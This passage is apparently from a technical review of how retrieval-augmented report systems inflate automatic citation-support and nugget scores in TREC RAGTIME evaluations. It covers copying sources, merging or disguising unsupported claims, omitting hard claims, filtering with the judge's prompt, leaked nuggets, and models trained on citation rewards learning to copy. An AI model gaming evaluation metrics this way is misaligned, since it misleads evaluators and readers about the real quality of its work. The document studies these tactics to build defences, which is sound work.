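| Merges them into one sentence | 7/8 = 0.88 | The same unsupported claims |
| Removes the citations and presents the claims as a summary | 7/7 = 1.00 | The same claims, now without a source |
| Deletes them | 7/7 = 1.00 | Three fewer claims |

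Deleting an unsupported claim is a real improvement. Merging or disguising it isn't, and copying may or may not be.

### Copying the source

A report can raise its score by copying sentences from its sources, because the support check tests only whether the cited document supports the sentence. A sentence copied word for word nearly always passes.

*Crucible @ Rag4Reports* describes two versions of the Crucible system that Dietz and Yang entered in a competition, which scored reports with Auto-ARGUE and the NIST assessors' nuggets. Both used the same 20 questions to find passages, but one condensed each passage into a sentence, while the other used the passage unchanged.

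| Version | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed | 0.684 | 0.425 | 0.480 |
| Copied | 0.965 | 0.470 | 0.586 |

The copied version had the highest F1 of all 16 entries. Its coverage also rose, because the copied passages contained extra facts that happened to answer the assessors' questions. Publishing coverage alongside support therefore doesn't reveal copying.

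Copied text can also mislead. Suppose a story says, "The repair will take eight months, the council announced in March. It now expects a year." A report that copies only the first sentence matches its source exactly but gives its reader an outdated figure.

An evaluator can detect copying by measuring how much of each sentence appears word for word in the cited document. Names, figures and marked quotations will always overlap, so the measure works better as a separate score than as an automatic penalty.

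### Merging claims and disguising new ones

Merging weak claims into one sentence raises the score because ARGUE penalises a sentence only once, however many of its claims fail. Merging claims at random would usually lower the score, since one bad claim makes a sentence fail even if its other claims are good. The system therefore has to identify the weak claims first, which it can do by checking its own citations. It could also split the seven sound claims into 14 short sentences, raising the score from 7/8 to 14/15, or 0.93.

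A system can raise its score by merging unsupported claims into a few long sentences, so that fewer sentences fail. The resulting report has many short, simple sentences and a few long ones that fail. Scoring a sample claim by claim would reveal the merging. A maximum sentence length limits how much a system can merge, and would also have prevented DFKI's one-sentence reports.

A report can avoid a penalty for an uncited claim by presenting it as a summary, because judges ignore uncited sentences that only restate cited ones. Suppose the footbridge report ends, "Overall, years of neglect led to the closure." Story A mentions rust but not neglect. A judge who mistakes the report's last sentence for a summary will ignore it, although it makes a new and serious accusation.

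If a report has a high share of uncited sentences that the score ignores, the evaluator has reason to compare each supposed summary with the cited sentences it summarises and penalise any that adds something. This takes little effort because all the text is already in the report.

### Leaving out the hard claims

A system can also raise its sentence precision and sentence support by avoiding hard claims. Suppose it could make ten easy claims, each with a 95% chance of being supported, and ten hard ones, each with a 60% chance. If it makes all 20, its expected sentence support is 0.775. If it makes only the easy ones, that rises to 0.95, but the expected number of supported claims falls from 15.5 to 9.5.

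If each omitted claim answers one of 20 nuggets, coverage falls from 0.775 to 0.475 and F1 from 0.775 to 0.63, so both measures detect the omission. But neither detects the omission of qualifications that nobody listed as nuggets, such as engineers disagreeing about whether the repair will last.

The clearest warning is a report with perfect support and no coverage. In TREC's score file for the Crucible run cru-ablR-LSR-, the citations support all 8 sentences of the report on topic 1023 and all 31 on topic 1024, but neither report answers any of its 19 nuggets. A failed search could have caused this as easily as excessive caution, but either way the support score doesn't help a reader who wanted answers.

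### Knowing the prompts or the questions

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues tested how much a system gains when its developers know how the evaluation works. They modified Crucible and ran it on 19 NeuCLIR requests whose nuggets were written by people without help from a language model. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote the reports and judged them through Auto-ARGUE.

| What the system used | What it did | Change in the automatic scores |
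|---|---|---|
| The judge's prompt for checking citations | Discarded sentences that failed the check | Citation support rose by 18–20% |
| The judge's prompt for matching nuggets | Discarded sentences that didn't answer its own questions | Nugget density rose by 11–140%, depending on report length |
| The assessors' nuggets | Used them in place of its own questions | Nugget recall rose by 44–59% |
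| The nuggets and the prompts | Did all of the above | All four measures reached 0.97–0.99 |

The percentages are relative to the unmodified system. The nugget-matching filter raised the fourth measure, the share of sentences that contain a nugget, by 3–7%. Filtering generally lowered nugget recall because it only removes sentences.

Part of the gain from filtering is real. Suppose a system writes 100 cited sentences, of which 70 are sound, and its filter accepts 81% of the sound sentences and 19% of the unsound ones. The filter keeps about 57 sound sentences and 6 unsound ones, so the share that are sound rises from 70% to about 90%. A judge with the same prompt and model accepts 63% of the sentences before filtering and nearly 100% afterwards, because it makes the same mistakes as the filter.

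Auto-ARGUE produced all the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain was real. The researchers themselves read two reports on one request, one from the basic system and one from a version that used both the prompts and the nuggets. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, although one of them found the modified report's citations more faithful. They recommend that future systems filter their citations.

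Knowing the nuggets is the more serious leak because they reveal what the reader wants, but predicting them from the request is arguably part of the system's job. At TREC 2025, Crucible's nugget recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when it chose its questions better. Lawrie and colleagues plan to make predicting the questions a separate task at RAGTIME in 2026. The score becomes misleading when a model similar to the system wrote the evaluator's questions, which is why Mayfield and colleagues want people to write them.

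### The Crucible runs at RAGTIME

RAGTIME offers a better test of filtering because it has both automatic and mostly human scores. TREC's *cru-ablR-* (2025) describes a run that used Auto-ARGUE's code to check that the cited document supported each sentence, and that both the sentence and the passage behind it answered one of the system's own questions. Dietz, Li and colleagues acknowledge in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that the high support scores are "by design", because the filter and the judge use exactly the same prompt.

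The run beat the organisers' baseline on sentence support by 0.190 in Auto-ARGUE's scores, but by only 0.009 in the human-assessed scores. TREC's *extractive-rag* (2025) describes this baseline as a system that extracts facts from documents and groups them, and does not mention a citation check.

Other runs have equally large gaps between their automatic and human-assessed scores, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The system in TREC's *lg_nt_4q12r3l_mt_c* (2025) checks every citation, looks for a substitute if one fails, and removes the sentence if it finds none. TREC's *auto_swarm_mt* (2025) describes an independent editor that checks citations after the report is complete. Neither description mentions Auto-ARGUE's prompts. TREC's *las_ag_sel_new_prompt* (2025) and TREC's *las_ag_sel_all_4.1* (2025), which used GPT-4.1, describe no citation check.

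Two more Crucible runs, TREC's *cru-ansR-bareconf-* (2025) and *cru-ansR-conf-* (2025), use the same system, the first without Auto-ARGUE's citation check and the second with it.

| Run | Citation check in its description | Auto-ARGUE | Human-assessed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cru-ablR- | Auto-ARGUE's | 0.961 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| cru-ansR-conf- | Auto-ARGUE's | 0.946 | 0.541 | 0.405 |
| cru-ansR-bareconf- | None | 0.827 | 0.487 | 0.340 |
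| auto_swarm_mt | Its own | 0.929 | 0.511 | 0.418 |
| lg_nt_4q12r3l_mt_c | Its own | 0.902 | 0.487 | 0.415 |
| las_ag_sel_new_prompt | None | 0.660 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| las_ag_sel_all_4.1 | None | 0.608 | 0.239 | 0.369 |
| extractive_rag | None | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.221 |

The filter raised the automatic score by 0.119 and the human-assessed score by 0.054, so the human gain was a little under half of the automatic one. The true share may be higher. If GPT-5 Mini rejected nearly all of the 32% of citations that the assessors didn't judge, the human gain on judged citations would be closer to 0.08, or two-thirds of the automatic gain.

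The gap was 0.340 without the filter, and the filter added only 0.065, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as the missing judgments or stricter assessors. This is only one pair of runs, but it is much better evidence about the filter than comparing cru-ablR- with an unrelated baseline.

Two other differences could also help the baseline with human assessors. Its sentences average about 70 characters, compared with about 150 for the Crucible team's short reports, so each contains less that could fail. It also worked from the original documents, whereas Crucible used machine translations, and a sentence can be faithful to a mistranslation. Translation is probably a minor factor, though, because the run lg_nt_4q12r3l_natv_c has almost the same gap (0.418), and its name suggests that it is the version of lg_nt_4q12r3l_mt_c that reads the original languages.

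Dietz and colleagues see another sign of inflation in TREC's 2025 RAG track. Human judges there gave three filtered Crucible runs quite different weighted precision scores (0.585, 0.686 and 0.798), while Auto-ARGUE's scores for the corresponding RAGTIME runs were nearly the same. They suggest this may reveal a weakness in the automatic judge. But RAGTIME's human-assessed scores, which they didn't yet have, are just as close together (0.541, 0.549 and 0.559). The contrast may be due more to the two tracks' different requests and documents than to the judge.

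### Citations to a summary of the source

A citation score also depends on which text the judge reads. Many systems shorten retrieved documents before the model writes its answer, to save time and money. If a system does this by summarising them and the judge checks citations against the summaries, the judge can't detect errors in the summaries.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measured the effect on 944 questions. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered from full passages or from versions shortened by different programs. An entailment model checked the citations first against the text Qwen2.5-7B had read, then against the original passages.

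| Text given to the model | Citation precision against that text | Citation precision against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A newly written summary | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Passages with words deleted | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The citations of a model that reads only a summary score far higher than those of a model that reads everything when they are checked against the summary, but far lower when they are checked against the original. On questions about research papers, the summary-based citations scored 0.55 against the summary and 0.06 against the original.

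The scores against the original are probably too low. The summaries didn't list the source of each statement, so Mody's program had to find it. The program took the ten original snippets with the most similar wording and kept any that supported the summary text by itself. If none did, the citation got no credit. This procedure misses statements that combine two snippets. It evidently misses other support too, because precision also fell, from 0.53 to 0.10, for the method that deletes words from a passage, and deleting words can't add many unsupported claims.

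A second entailment model scored the summaries 0.78 and 0.13 on a sample of 100 questions, but nobody compared either model's decisions with human ones. The gap is convincing evidence that the two checks measure different things, though it doesn't show that 88% of the citations were bad.

Evaluators can prevent this inflation by accepting only citations to original documents, as TREC does, and giving the judge the original text. Developers who use summaries can link each summary sentence to the source sentences it came from. Selecting whole sentences preserves that link automatically, so that method has the same score in both columns.

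### Citation scores as training rewards

A gap in a scoring rule matters more when the score is a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely, so even a habit that raises the score by accident can become common.

*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent partly on a citation reward. A judge gives each claim an F1 for how well the cited snippets support it and whether they are relevant. The reward is:

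citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited sources that exist

A report whose citations all lead to real snippets therefore gets 0.4 even if none of the snippets supports the claim it is cited for. The judge also reads all the snippets for a claim together, so adding an irrelevant snippet to a good one probably doesn't lower the score.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this reward and gives every uncited claim a precision of 1. If the judge decides that the claim needs no citation, its recall is presumably also 1, so it scores as well as a perfectly cited one. The average F1 of a report with four cited claims would then rise from 0.5 to (2 + 4)/8 = 0.75 if the model added four introductory sentences that needed no citation. Both projects also use rubrics to reward content, which should reduce the benefit of adding empty sentences.

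These weaknesses in the formulas don't prove that the trained models exploited them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that models trained to be faithful to their sources learned to copy them, and that common defences only shifted the problem. It also cites earlier findings that rewarding only precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers, and that in AI search engines, more precise citations came with more copying and lower ratings for usefulness. Its remedy is "authored-sentence credit", which, as the name suggests, favours sentences that the model wrote itself.

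*Copying Is Not Grounding* mentions another 2026 method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. That may be sensible when quoting a law or a dosage, but a report made of copied passages leaves the reader to work out how they fit together.

*FineRef* (2026) makes it harder to trade content for citations. Its model writes an answer, identifies the citation errors and corrects them. The answer and the correction each earn +1 if both citation quality and answer quality reach a minimum, and −1 otherwise. Excellent citations therefore can't make up for a poor answer, but the model gains nothing from this reward by exceeding the minimum. A separate reward gives corrections +1 whenever neither quality score falls, so a correction that changes nothing also earns +1.

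### What the defences can stop

Hiding the nuggets prevents a system from tailoring its report to them, but only until the organisers release them. RAGTIME's organisers gave participants the NeuCLIR 2024 nuggets as development data and tuned their own baseline's prompts on that task. High scores on those requests are now weak evidence of progress. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run the evaluation without showing developers the nuggets or prompts. Otherwise, organisers need new requests each year.

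Filtering raises a system's score much less when the judge uses a different model and prompt from the system's filter. In the example with 63 remaining sentences, a judge with the same accuracy but independent errors would accept about 75% of them instead of nearly all. Real models share some errors, so the figure would probably be higher. Organisers can make it harder to match the filter to the judge by choosing the judge after the submission deadline.

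Length limits discourage padding but do little to prevent disguised claims, and a tight limit may lead systems to leave out qualifications. Publishing nugget coverage beside sentence support exposes reports with little content, but it won't detect a system that copies useful passages.

Human spot checks can catch every kind of inflation described here if the sample includes uncited sentences and the checkers read the original sources. The sample doesn't have to be large to reveal a serious problem. If 90% of a system's sentences are sound, a random sample of 100 estimates that share with a standard error of about three percentage points. That is enough to cast doubt on an automatic score of 0.96 when the true figure is 0.80, but not when it is 0.93.

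Organisers can also ask participants whether they used the judge's prompts, and have them submit a second run without the filter. Most of the gap between Crucible's automatic and human-assessed scores was there before the filter, which we know only because there was an unfiltered run to compare.
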